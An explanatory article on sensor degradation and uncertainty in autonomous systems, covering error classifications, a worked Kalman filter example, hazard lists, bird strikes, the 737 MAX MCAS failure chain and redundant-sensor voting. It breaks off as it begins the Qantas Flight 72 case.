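# Sensor degradation and uncertainty in autonomous systems: errors from outside and from inside

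## How an autonomous system forms a picture of its surroundings, and where errors enter

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses what to do and does it without continuous human control. Examples include self-driving cars, inspection drones, planetary landers and warehouse robots. Because the machine has no direct access to the world, it works from a state estimate, which is its best guess of its own position, motion and surroundings, with a stated uncertainty. If the estimate is wrong, the machine may carry out a plan that suits the estimated situation but not the real one.

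Bad estimates often begin with sensor degradation, a partial loss of a sensor's accuracy, range or availability. It can be sudden, as when mud hits a camera lens, or gradual, as when a gyroscope drifts over months. Estimates can also be bad when the sensors work well, because software can process accurate data incorrectly and designers can omit something from their models that turns out to matter.

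### From sensor to action

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook based on a Stanford course, divides the work into three stages: see, think and act. Software first turns raw signals into local observations, such as the distance to a wall. It then combines these observations over time into the state estimate and uses that to choose a behaviour. Finally, it computes a path, and controllers drive the motors to follow it. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on machines in which software senses and controls a physical process, uses five layers: perception, communication, computation, control and actuation. The finer division helps because it gives the data links their own layer.

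An error can enter at every link in the chain. When a drone inspects a bridge, for example, low sun can wash out the camera image before any software runs. The detection software can mistake a shadow on the concrete for a gap. A range measurement can reach the main computer late, when the drone has already moved. The estimator can give too much weight to the wrong sensor, and the planner can then pick a route that would be safe only if it ran one metre further left. A worn motor can deliver less thrust than the controller ordered. The drone then moves in a way that the estimator did not predict, so the next round of sensing starts from a worse guess.

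Some error arises even when nothing is broken. For a quadrotor drone, Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates of 30 camera frames a second for object detection, 10 updates a second for the path planner and only 2 for the 3D map. At 10 m/s, for example, the drone travels 5 m between map updates.

Small errors can also grow as they pass down the chain. Accelerometers measure gravity along with motion, so the software needs to know the vehicle's tilt to subtract gravity. If the tilt estimate is off by a constant 0.1 degree, for example, the software mistakes about 0.017 m/s² of gravity for acceleration, and after one minute the position estimate is off by about 31 m. *UncerTax*, a classification of uncertainty in robots from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, labels errors that spread like this "cascading".

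### Errors from outside and from inside

An exogenous error has a cause outside the system, such as fog, ice, a bird or radio interference. An endogenous error has a cause inside it, such as a drifting sensor, a computer fault or faulty software logic. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since replacing a camera does not help if the problem is fog.

A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in a component. It may lead to a failure, which is the loss of a function that the system should perform. The usual reference for these terms, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, treats faults, errors and failures as the threats to a system's dependability. Gansch and Adee argue in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* that automated driving adds another threat, the performance limitation. Nobody can write a complete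 specification for driving on open roads, so every part may work as specified while the car still does the wrong thing. For example, a camera that meets its data sheet but cannot see through fog has a performance limitation, not a fault.

Errors from outside can be hard to separate from errors from inside because one cause often leads to another. An aircraft measures its airspeed with a probe that takes in air through a small opening. If ice blocks the opening, the probe reports a pressure that no longer follows the aircraft's speed. The ice is outside, so the error is exogenous. But the blocked probe is also a component in an abnormal condition, and the flight computer receives only a bad number from one of the aircraft's own parts. If the ice formed because the probe's heater had burned out, a defect inside the aircraft also contributed to the error, and two engineers could reasonably classify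 it differently.

In Senanayake's (2024) *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI and Robot Learning*, partial observability, in which a robot sees only part of what matters, is also hard to classify as internal or external. It is an internal source of uncertainty when it results from limited hardware or a model that cannot process the view, and an external one when it results from a change in the surroundings. UncerTax classifies sensor noise as external, but Gammelli and colleagues describe a sonar whose noise comes mainly from its own timing circuits.

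External and internal sources of error also occur together in field data. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2026) describes 23 minutes of recorded outdoor drone flight. Changing light and moving objects disrupted the drone's estimates, as did a shortage of onboard computing power and vibration from a poorly mounted sensor. In such cases, recording the whole chain of causes is probably more useful than arguing over a single label.

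### Random and systematic error

Errors differ in how they behave over repeated readings as well as in where they come from. Random error varies unpredictably from reading to reading, while systematic error recurs under the same conditions. A wrong calibration is the usual example of systematic error.

Averaging repeated readings reduces random error but doesn't remove bias, which is a constant error. Suppose an altimeter has independent random errors with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of 10 m. The mean of 100 readings then has a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1 m. If the altimeter also has a bias of 100 m, the mean is still off by about 100 m. A sensor can therefore be precise, giving nearly the same value each time, but inaccurate.

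Both systematic and random errors can be exogenous (from outside the system) or endogenous (from inside it). The steel in a building deflects a compass, which is a systematic exogenous error, while a badly calibrated camera produces a systematic endogenous one. Gusts of wind cause random exogenous errors, and electronic noise causes random endogenous ones.

Systematic and random errors are also harder to tell apart outside the laboratory. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a sonar with small, symmetric noise that tends to overestimate the distance to certain materials because they reflect its pulses coherently. The error is systematic at any one wall, but it comes and goes as a robot passes many different walls, so it looks random in the log.

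### Chance, missing knowledge and what the model leaves out

Another distinction concerns what the designers know. Aleatory (or aleatoric) uncertainty is variation that an analysis treats as chance, such as the strength of the next gust. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or better measurement can reduce it. This distinction differs from the one between random and systematic error. A bias is systematic whether or not engineers know its size. If they suspect a bias but do not know its size, it is a source of epistemic uncertainty. Once they have measured it, they can subtract it, which leaves almost no uncertainty from that bias.

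The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Gansch and Adee imagine a universe with two idealised planets. Newton's laws give the exact future position of each planet from its starting position and speed. An observer who only tallies where the planets have appeared gets a probability for each region of space. The planets are the same in both cases, but only the second model contains chance. Fauriat (2026) draws a general conclusion from this kind of case in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, an essay whose prose, the author discloses, was generated by a language model. Fauriat concludes that the boundary lies where the analyst decided to stop refining the model.

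A system can include both of these in its stated uncertainty. It cannot include the possibility of conditions or faults that its designers did not model, which Gansch and Adee call ontological uncertainty. In their example, a third planet turns up and both models fail at once. Fauriat uses the same term and writes that error bars do not reflect what lies outside the model at all.

Gansch and Adee try reserving some probability for the unknown in a camera system whose model contains only cars and pedestrians. In their illustrative numbers, 60% of the objects on the road are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. The system reports nothing for 4.5% of the cars and pedestrians and for 70% of the other objects, so about 63% of the objects it misses are neither cars nor pedestrians.

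That is useful to know about a design, but the 10% is a guess, and it covers a gap the analysts had already thought of. Fauriat objects that any formal treatment of what a model leaves out is itself a model with omissions. This seems right, though it is no reason to skip the exercise. Gansch and Adee expect more from monitoring the system in the field after release than from any tolerance built in beforehand, because designers can only build in tolerance for problems they know about.

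Senanayake uses "unknown unknowns" to mean epistemic uncertainty, but Gansch and Adee call epistemic uncertainty the "known-unknown" and use "unknown-unknown" for what the model omits.

### One update of a Kalman filter

Robots very widely use the Kalman filter to compute a state estimate. The filter combines a prediction with a sensor reading, weights each by its stated reliability, and uses those same reliabilities to calculate the uncertainty of the result. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, so the stated uncertainty can leave out errors that don't fit this model.

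In an illustrative update, an aircraft's filter uses its last estimate and the aircraft's rate of climb to predict an altitude of 1,000 m, with a standard deviation of 20 m. The altimeter reads 1,030 m, with a standard deviation of 10 m.

1. The residual, the difference between what the sensor reports and what the system predicted, is 1,030 − 1,000 = 30 m.
2. The weight on the reading, known as the Kalman gain, is the prediction's variance (the square of its standard deviation) divided by the sum of the two variances: 20² / (20² + 10²) = 400/500 = 0.8.
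3. The new estimate is 1,000 + 0.8 × 30 = 1,024 m.
4. The new variance is (1 − 0.8) × 400 = 80, which gives a standard deviation of √80, or about 8.9 m.

The estimate is closer to the reading than to the prediction because the reading is more reliable. The estimate's standard deviation is smaller than that of either one because the filter combines them as independent evidence.

If the altimeter has a hidden bias of 100 m, it reads 1,130 m. The residual is then 130 m, the weight is still 0.8, and the estimate becomes 1,104 m. The bias has moved the estimate by 80 m, about nine stated standard deviations, but the stated standard deviation is still 8.9 m. The reading does not appear in steps 2 and 4, because the weight and the new variance depend only on standard deviations fixed before the reading arrived. A bias that those standard deviations don't account for therefore cannot increase the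 stated uncertainty. The same holds for the general matrix form that Gammelli and colleagues derive.

The error grows with further readings. Suppose that uncertainty about the aircraft's motion brings the prediction's standard deviation back to 20 m before each new reading, so that the weight stays at 0.8. The bias then shifts the estimate by 80 m after the first reading, 96 m after the second and 99 m after the third, while its contribution to the residual shrinks from 100 m to 20 m to 4 m. Prediction and sensor soon agree on an altitude that is about 100 m wrong. Engineers therefore add separate tests of the residual, which are most likely to detect a sudden bias at the first bad reading.

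Lanegger and colleagues provoked this kind of overconfidence in a real estimator, RoVIO, which combines a camera with inertial sensors. They flew a drone fast enough to blur the images and steered it towards featureless surfaces. On two of the three axes, the true error exceeded three times the standard deviation RoVIO reported, about 60 and 120 seconds into the flight. Errors that large should occur about 0.3% of the time if the reported standard deviations are correct.

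They give two explanations. The first is that real sensor errors often do not follow a bell curve, and engineers tune the stated variances until the robot performs acceptably, so the variances no longer describe the sensor. The second is that the estimator can absorb a disturbance into its running estimate of the inertial sensors' bias. The residuals then stay small, and the estimator reports low uncertainty around a wrong position. One deliberately disturbed flight cannot show how often this happens in service. Neither explanation is specific to RoVIO, and DLIO, another estimator on the same drone, outputs no uncertainty figure.

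### How published taxonomies sort the sources

Researchers have drawn up several checklists of uncertainty that overlap heavily. *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, classifies uncertainty by where in the system it occurs, its type, its degree and when it emerges. The scale for degree ends at an inability to become aware of a gap in knowledge, which comes close to unknown uncertainty. *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 2* groups specific sources of uncertainty under environment, models, functions, goals and resources. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) describes a 2017 overview with nearly the same groups.

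UncerTax is more detailed, with 13 dimensions, including whether an uncertainty's origin is external or internal. Its developers drew on a survey of practitioners working with four different robots and on language-model output that practitioners checked, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026). Such lists are mostly useful for helping people think of what to check. Fraunhofer's researchers, for example, used theirs to work out which tests a logistics robot needed.

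Khan and colleagues offer counts. They coded 186 studies from 2015 to 2026 by the sources of uncertainty that each one discusses.

| Source of uncertainty | Studies (of 186) |
|---|---|
| Environment and physical process | 108 |
| Data, sensing and perception | 66 |
| Knowledge, models and decisions | 61 |
| Communication and infrastructure | 61 |
| Human behaviour | 44 |
| Cyberattacks | 42 |
| Requirements, specification and testing | 30 |
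| Runtime operation and resources | 21 |

The counts add up to 433, so the average study covers more than two sources. The groups also mix exogenous and endogenous errors. For instance, "communication and infrastructure" includes both network delays and failing hardware. Khan and colleagues could assign 185 studies to a stage: 91 concern uncertainty in operation, 35 in development or testing, and 59 in both. About half of these studies therefore deal with uncertainty that was present, at least in part, before the machine went into operation.

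These figures measure what researchers write about and are a poor guide to how often each source causes an accident. Khan and colleagues searched mainly software-engineering and cyber-physical-systems venues, and 72 of the 186 studies came from a single journal on industrial computing. Sensing might well have ranked higher in a search of the robotics conferences.

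## Listing what can go wrong, outside the system and inside it

Engineers who want to make a system robust usually begin with a written list of hazards. A useful entry gives the cause, its physical effect on a sensor, the resulting error in the state estimate, and what the machine would then do. Engineers can build such a list with failure modes and effects analysis, a method from the 1940s in which they work out how each component can fail and what would follow. The method works well for errors from inside the system but less well for those from outside, because it starts from the system's components. Engineers therefore also have to list hazards in the surroundings, such as fog and birds.

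### Where the system should work

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and light, for which engineers design a system. It sets the scope of the list of hazards. The system has to handle hazards inside the domain, but only has to recognise those outside it and stay away or stop. The limits of the domain should be measurable, such as "visibility of at least 150 m" rather than "light fog", so that engineers can test them.

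Aviation rules treat ice in a similar way. *AC 21.17-4* contains the US Federal Aviation Administration's criteria for powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and cruise on wings, as many planned air taxis do. A manufacturer that seeks approval for flight in only some icing conditions must provide a way to detect the others, show that the aircraft can avoid or leave them, and prohibit intentional flight into them. The same three provisions would suit most ODD limits. Without a way to detect the conditions outside a limit, the system would rely on somebody else to notice that the weather has changed.

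### Tracing one hazard to an action

An illustrative shuttle bus has an operational design domain (ODD) of mapped city streets, speeds up to 40 km/h and visibility of at least 150 m. It finds pedestrians with a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 3 m/s², the shuttle needs about 26 m to stop from 40 km/h.

Fog droplets scatter the laser light on its way out and again on its way back. In clear air, the echo from a pedestrian weakens with the square of the distance R. Fog multiplies it by a further factor of e^(−2σR), where σ measures how strongly the fog scatters light and is roughly 3 divided by the visibility in metres. Suppose the lidar can just detect a pedestrian in dark clothing at 60 m in clear air. The range in fog is then the distance at which the echo is as weak as that one:

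- At a visibility of 150 m, σ is 0.02 per metre and the range is about 32 m, which leaves 6 m to spare.
- At a visibility of 50 m, σ is 0.06 per metre and the range is about 19 m, which is too short for the shuttle to stop.

The shuttle can stop within 19 m only if it drives at 33 km/h or less, and that leaves no margin. The action in this entry is therefore to slow well below 33 km/h or, since 50 m is outside the ODD, to stop somewhere safe. The entry also needs a way to measure visibility, because a lidar scan with no pedestrian in it can look much the same whether the road is empty or fog is hiding someone.

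### Six sensors and seven hazards

An engineer repeats this exercise for every sensor and every hazard. The table lists typical physical effects on six common sensors. An inertial unit contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, and an air-data probe measures the pressure or direction of the air flowing past an aircraft.

| Sensor | Fog | Rain | Glare | Dirt | Ice | Ageing | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
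| Camera | Low contrast | Drops blur the view | Saturated image | Hidden patches | Covered lens | Dead pixels, shifted mount | Flicker from lamps |
| Lidar | Short range, false echoes | Short range, false echoes | More noise | Blind sector | Covered window | Weaker laser | False points from other lidars |
| Radar | Very little | Some loss, clutter | None | Loss if mud is wet | Loss if ice is wet | Calibration drift | Noise or ghosts from other radars |
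| Satellite navigation | None | Very little | None | Very little | Loss under wet snow | Worn antenna or cable | Lost or false position |
| Inertial unit | None | None | None | None | Bias shifts with cold | Growing bias | Errors from vibration |
| Air-data probe | None | Water in pressure lines | None | Blocked opening | Blocked opening, stuck vane | Failed heater, worn bearing | Very little |

The entries are qualitative because the size of each loss depends on the sensor model, where it is mounted on the vehicle, and how dense the fog or rain is. A range measured for one lidar can be badly wrong for another, so the numbers in a real list should come from tests of the actual sensor.

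The differences between rows mostly follow from physics. A car radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 4 mm, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so its waves pass through fog almost undisturbed. Lidar light is scattered strongly because its wavelength is smaller than the droplet. roboticlab.eu's *Sources of Instability*, a master's-level course text, therefore recommends combining radar with visible-light and infrared cameras in fog.

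A sensor that withstands bad weather can still be unreliable. An inertial unit works in any fog, but its position estimate drifts within minutes. Satellite navigation works in rain, but a weak transmitter nearby can drown out its signals, and a more elaborate one can imitate them. The entries in the interference column are also the least settled. As more vehicles and roadside units carry radars and lidars, more of their signals reach each other's sensors, and according to roboticlab.eu, nobody has characterised the resulting problems for all sensor types.

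### What a faulty reading looks like

The list should also describe how each error appears in the data the computer receives, because a detection method that works for one kind of bad reading can miss another. The usual fault types are bias, drift (a bias that grows), a stuck value, a spike, a dropout and a delay. In this hypothetical example, a drone descends at 2 m/s, and its height sensor reports in metres once a second.

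| | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True height | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Bias of 3 m | 23 | 21 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| Drift of 0.5 m per second | 20 | 18.5 | 17 | 15.5 | 14 | 12.5 |
| Stuck from 1 s | 20 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Spike at 3 s | 20 | 18 | 16 | 45 | 12 | 10 |
| Dropout at 2 s and 3 s | 20 | 18 | none | none | 12 | 10 |
| Delay of 1 s | 22 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 |

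The dropout is the easiest of these to notice because the sensor returns no number. The stuck value is probably the most dangerous here. Each reading is plausible by itself, and a drone that keeps descending until its sensor reads 1 m will hit the ground after 10 s. Drift is much slower in most real sensors, which makes it harder to catch.

During a steady descent, the delay produces the same error as a bias of 2 m. Engineers can tell the two apart only when the drone changes speed. If it hovers, the delayed reading catches up within a second, but a biased reading stays wrong. Engineers therefore sometimes have to change how a machine is moving to diagnose its sensors.

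None of these patterns identifies the cause. A vane frozen in place by ice and a vane with a seized bearing both give a stuck value, though the first error comes from outside the system and the second from inside it.

### When something has broken, and when nothing has

Two international standards for road vehicles divide the hazards between them. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a stuck sensor, corrupted memory or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the relevant driving situation arises and how well the driver or others could control the outcome. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are. The engineers then set safety goals and derive hardware requirements from them, such as a limit on sensor noise.

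ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. It deals with foreseeable misuse and the performance limitations that Gansch and Adee describe. For example, it covers low sun saturating a working camera. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. Developers then try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to find the unknown ones, which is where unknown uncertainty enters the process.

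roboticlab.eu presents ISO 21448 as the standard for robustness against adversarial attacks, in which someone alters a road sign, for instance, so that a neural network misreads it. That is a mistake. Deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity, which has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

One event can need entries under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. If mud covers a working camera, the camera has reached a performance limitation, which falls under ISO 21448. If the mud stays because the washer pump has failed, there is also a malfunction, which falls under ISO 26262. When a team splits its list between two departments, one for each standard, each department can easily leave such a case to the other.

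### Birds

A bird can be an obstacle, a source of impact damage or a false target, and each needs its own entry in the list. Kolomiiets (2026), in *Open versioned aggregates of the FAA National Wildlife Strike Database (1990–2026)*, counts a record 24,458 reported wildlife strikes on civil aircraft in 2025, 901 of which caused damage.

A hazard list that ranks birds by frequency alone would put them in the wrong order, because the most common birds are not the most harmful. Songbirds account for 41% of the strikes in which someone identified the animal, but only 1.5% of songbird reports involve damage, compared with 36% for waterfowl such as ducks and geese. Kolomiiets's totals imply about 3,000 damaging waterfowl strikes and about 1,300 damaging songbird strikes, although there were ten times as many songbird reports.

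Body mass explains much of the difference. According to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024*, each additional 100 g of body mass raises the likelihood of damage by about one percentage point among the birds that aircraft hit most often. These figures are all shares of reported strikes, not risks per flight. Airports and airlines now report many more harmless strikes than they did in 1990, which probably explains most of the fall in the share that caused damage, from 17.5% to 3.7%.

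On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, flew into a flock of Canada geese shortly after take-off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all thrust, and the crew landed on the Hudson River. Everyone survived.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that each engine of US Airways Flight 1549 had taken in at least two geese of about 8 lb (3.6 kg). One goose in each engine reached the core, the inner part that compresses and burns air to drive the fan. The certification test for the core used a single bird of 2.5 lb (1.1 kg), less than a third of the mass of one goose. *US Airways Flight 1549 Ditching on the Hudson River* (Reichel) describes another test, in which a 4 lb (1.8 kg) bird went into the fan and the engine only had to shut down safely afterwards.

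The accident differed from the test in fan speed as well as mass. The rules required 100%, but the fans were turning at about 80% when they met the geese. A faster fan hits a bird harder, which is the worst case for the fan blades, but it also flings more of the bird outwards, away from the core. A slower fan is therefore a harsher test of the core, and the NTSB recommended testing at the lowest speed an engine would have in a normal climb. The FAA has since added bird-ingestion tests, as Broderick reports in *FAA Expands Engine Bird-Ingestion Certification Testing Requirements*.

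Industry and FAA specialists told NTSB investigators that an engine able to survive geese of this size would be impractically heavy and inefficient, and the NTSB did not conclude that engines should meet that standard. Screens in front of the engines would add at least 1,000 lb (450 kg) each, could ice over, and could break off and do more damage than a bird. Some hazards therefore stay on the list with no design change to remove them. In this case, safety depends on avoiding the birds and being able to land without power.

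The geese were at about 2,700 feet, while most strikes occur within 500 feet of the ground. That height is less unusual than it seems, because above 500 feet, strikes on commercial aircraft fall by only 34% with each additional 1,000 feet, according to the FAA. The band from 2,501 to 3,500 feet should therefore have about 44% (0.66²) as many strikes as the band from 501 to 1,500 feet.

The crew also lacked information about their own aircraft. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines, but combustion had never stopped. Engine sensors could show that there was a problem but not what kind of damage had caused it, so the NTSB recommended developing a system that could identify the damage. The equivalent for an autonomous aircraft is a state estimate that includes its own condition, since an autopilot that misjudges the damage could waste time in the same way.

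**False targets.** The controller who handled departures from LaGuardia had set his radar display to show only returns that the system had matched to known aircraft. Unmatched returns could be birds, boats or rain, and displaying them all would have made it impossible to control traffic. The NTSB considered his choice appropriate. Designers of drone radar face the same trade-off. If their software discards birds as clutter, the drone no longer swerves unnecessarily, but it also can't avoid a goose.

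**Drones and air taxis.** Air taxis are expected to cruise below 4,000 feet for whole flights, and about 88% of reported bird strikes on conventional aircraft happen below that height, according to *Experimental evaluation of bird strikes in urban air mobility* (Devta, Metz and Armanini, 2025). The FAA requires powered-lift aircraft to be able to continue flying and land safely after hitting a 2.2 lb (1 kg) bird. European regulators have proposed the same mass for a single bird and 0.45 kg for birds in a flock. The structure of a large airliner must withstand a 1.8 kg bird, according to *Aircraft Certification for Bird Strike Risk*.

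Aerospace America's *Should air taxis be as resilient to bird strikes as helicopters* reports that the developer Overair called the American rule "overly broad" and that Airbus objected to its differences from the European rule. The FAA kept the 1 kg figure, which it took from its helicopter rules, and pointed to the low heights at which these aircraft will fly. It also requires the propellers of Joby's S4 air taxi to withstand a 1.8 kg bird. It did not adopt a proposed requirement for a bird-deterrent system.

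A goose could still exceed the limit by a wide margin. When an air taxi flying at 90 m/s hits a 1 kg bird, the impact energy is about 4 kJ. Devta and colleagues add the bird's own speed, which matters more for slower aircraft, and their figures put a Canada goose's at about 18 m/s. A 3.6 kg goose approaching head-on at that speed would hit with about 21 kJ, or five times as much. Small drones flown under the FAA's Part 107 rules don't need an airworthiness certificate, so no impact test applies and the operator has to keep them away from birds.

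### One causal chain: the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and the events leading to each crash began with one sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

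1. **The sensor gave a false angle.** The Lion Air mechanics had replaced the left sensor the day before the accident. The replacement had a bias of 21 degrees, and nobody detected it, as Keneally (2019) reports in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*. At a true angle of 5 degrees, for example, it would have reported 26.
2. **The false angle spread.** Several systems on the aircraft use this measurement. The EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, examines the effects of a failed sensor on the air-data computers, autothrottle, stall warning, control forces and flight director, which gives pilots steering guidance. A single fault could therefore look like several unrelated ones to the crew.
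3. **Software acted on it.** The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down at high angles of attack when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. The false reading made it move the horizontal tail to lower the nose, though the true angle was safe.
4. **The action repeated.** Pilots could counter the movement with switches on the control column. The sensor still gave a high angle, however, so MCAS activated again.
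5. **The crews lost control.** The Ethiopian investigators' probable cause begins with these repeated nose-down inputs, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

Under the two car standards, the first step was a malfunction but the third was not, because the software did what its designers had specified. Engineers looking only for broken components would have found the sensor but missed the third step, which was the more important problem.

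Indonesian investigators concluded that relying on one sensor made MCAS vulnerable, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. They also criticised Boeing for not telling pilots about MCAS and found that the alert for a disagreement between the two sensors was not working. Boeing's hazard assessment included unwanted MCAS activation but rated it "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so a list can include the right hazard and still understate its severity.

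Investigators disagree about why the sensor failed on Ethiopian 302. The NTSB concluded that an object, probably a bird, had struck the vane, which would make the error external and place it with the bird hazards. The Ethiopian bureau blamed an electrical defect. If so, the error was internal, and the manufacturer should check other sensors for the same defect.

A bird strike, an electrical defect and the Lion Air sensor's bias all result in a false high angle, and in each case the flaw in MCAS was that it did not check the angle against a second sensor. Preventing these failures takes different measures, such as protecting the vane from birds or calibrating the sensor better, but comparing the two sensors could have caught the false reading in all three cases. Boeing's revised software makes this comparison and does not activate MCAS when the sensors disagree.

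The pilots' role is also disputed. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that American and French investigators objected to the Ethiopian report's treatment of the flight recorders. Some people involved in the investigation thought the crew's performance played an even greater role than the design. Even on that view, MCAS created the emergency that the crew had to handle. An autonomous aircraft would have no crew to rely on, so its designers would have to treat step 3 as the end of the chain.

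### How such lists fail

Hazard lists often fail because they treat hazards one at a time. Suppose the illustrative shuttle has a dirty lidar window that halves the returning signal. In clear air, this cuts the lidar's range from 60 m to 42 m. With a clean window, fog at the ODD limit cuts it to 32 m. Either condition alone leaves enough room for the 26 m stop, but together they cut the range to about 25 m, and the shuttle can no longer stop in time.

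The engine tests for the A320 had a similar gap. One test sent a large bird into the fan and another sent a smaller bird into the core, but none sent a large bird into the core. Engineers can't test every combination. The 42 cells in the sensor table above form 861 pairs and 11,480 groups of three. Engineers can reduce the number by starting with hazards that share a cause. Cold weather, for example, can ice a lens, weaken a battery and shift a gyroscope's bias on the same morning.

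Slow ageing is easy to miss because it can happen without anything breaking. *Machines that know they are aging* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that has inspected pipelines for two years. Its battery has lost capacity and its depth sensors have drifted, yet its software still plans missions as if everything were new. Suppose, as an illustration, that a mission uses 75% of a new battery's charge. If the battery later holds only 80% of its original charge, the vehicle can still get home. If instead growth on the hull raises power use by 10%, the mission needs 82.5% of a new battery's charge, and the vehicle can still get home. If both happen, the mission needs more charge than the battery holds, so the vehicle runs out of power on the way back even though no component has failed.

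Chin and colleagues propose giving the power, sensing, memory and computing systems a continuously updated health score from 1 to 0, which the planner would use to choose shorter or simpler missions. They also warn that a machine could overcorrect and enter a safe mode long before it needs to. They support the proposal with argument and with simulations for which they give no figures, and it depends on models of wear that may not fit field conditions. A simpler option is to give each entry on ageing in the list a date or a number of operating hours at which someone has to measure the component again.

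A correct list can also become wrong when the system's use changes. If the shuttle's operator raises its top speed from 40 to 50 km/h, the stopping distance grows from 26 m to 39 m. The lidar's range at the fog limit is still 32 m, so the shuttle can no longer stop within that range and the fog entry is wrong. Similarly, the planners of one lunar lander moved its landing site after engineers had designed the software, and the new terrain contributed to a crash. After a change of route, speed, payload or site, engineers should therefore recheck the whole list, including entries that seem unrelated to the change.

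## Comparing redundant sensors and computers

Redundancy means having more than one way to obtain the same measurement or perform the same function. Many systems carry two, three or four copies of a sensor or computer and compare their outputs, whereas the original MCAS on the 737 MAX relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. How much redundancy helps depends on the number of copies, how the software combines their outputs, and whether a single event can disable several copies at once.

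### Two, three and four copies

With two copies, software can detect a disagreement but can't tell which copy is wrong. If one altimeter reads 300 m and the other 450 m, the software can only raise an alarm and stop using either reading. That is often enough for a warehouse robot, which can stop where it is, but an aircraft in flight has to keep moving, so it needs a third copy to keep the measurement after a failure. If two altimeters read 300 m and the third reads 450 m, the software can reject the 450 m reading.

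Once the system has discarded the faulty altimeter, it has two left, and if one of those fails, the system can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. A system with four copies can outvote one failure and, later, another. Four computers can also handle a rarer problem, in which a faulty computer sends different values to the others, for example because one reads a weak signal as a 0 and another reads it as a 1. If one of three computers fails this way, the two healthy ones may never reach the same conclusion, but with four, the three healthy ones can agree by exchanging the values they received.

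Extra sensors also fail. If each sensor fails on average once in 10,000 hours, one of a pair fails about every 5,000 hours. A robot that stops whenever its two sensors disagree therefore stops about twice as often as a single-sensor robot would make errors. The stops are much safer than the errors, but the operator has to put up with them.

### Three ways to combine the readings

**Majority voting** suits outputs that should be identical, such as "landing gear down" or the results of three computers that run the same program on the same data. Readings from separate sensors are almost never identical, so designers have to set a tolerance, which can give ambiguous results. Suppose three height sensors read 100, 103 and 106 m and the tolerance is 4 m. The 103 m reading agrees with both others, but those two differ by 6 m, so a vote doesn't settle which pair is right.

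**Mid-value selection** takes the middle reading, here 103 m, and needs no tolerance. A single faulty sensor, however wrong, can't pull the result outside the range of the two healthy readings.

**Averaging with outlier rejection** discards any reading too far from the others and averages the rest. In another illustrative case, the sensors read 99.6, 100.2 and 131.0 m. A plain average gives 110.3 m, which is wrong by about 10 m. If the software rejects readings more than 5 m from the middle value of 100.2 m, it discards the 131.0 m reading and averages the other two to get 99.9 m.

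When all the sensors work, averaging their readings is more accurate than taking the middle value. If each of three sensors has independent, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1 m, the standard deviation is 0.58 m for the average and 0.67 m for the middle value. Averaging can also cancel errors of opposite sign. For example, when an aircraft slips sideways, the airflow shifts the angle-of-attack readings on the two sides of the nose in opposite directions.

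The drawback of averaging is that a sensor that drifts upwards stays in the average until it reaches the rejection limit of 5 m, by which time it has raised the result by about 1.7 m. When the software rejects the sensor, the result drops back by the same amount, and a fast controller may react to this. The middle value does not jump in this way. For three similar sensors it is probably the safer default, since it adds only 0.09 m of noise in this example.

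Designers must also decide how long to tolerate a bad reading. If the software permanently discards a sensor at the first spike, a few harmless spikes can rule out every copy of the sensor. If it waits too long, bad data gets through. A common compromise is to briefly replace the live data with the last good value, then check the sensor again.

### Qantas Flight 72

The flight control computers of the Airbus A330 used this compromise. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the aircraft had three data units that supplied airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other measurements. Two of them worked normally throughout the flight.

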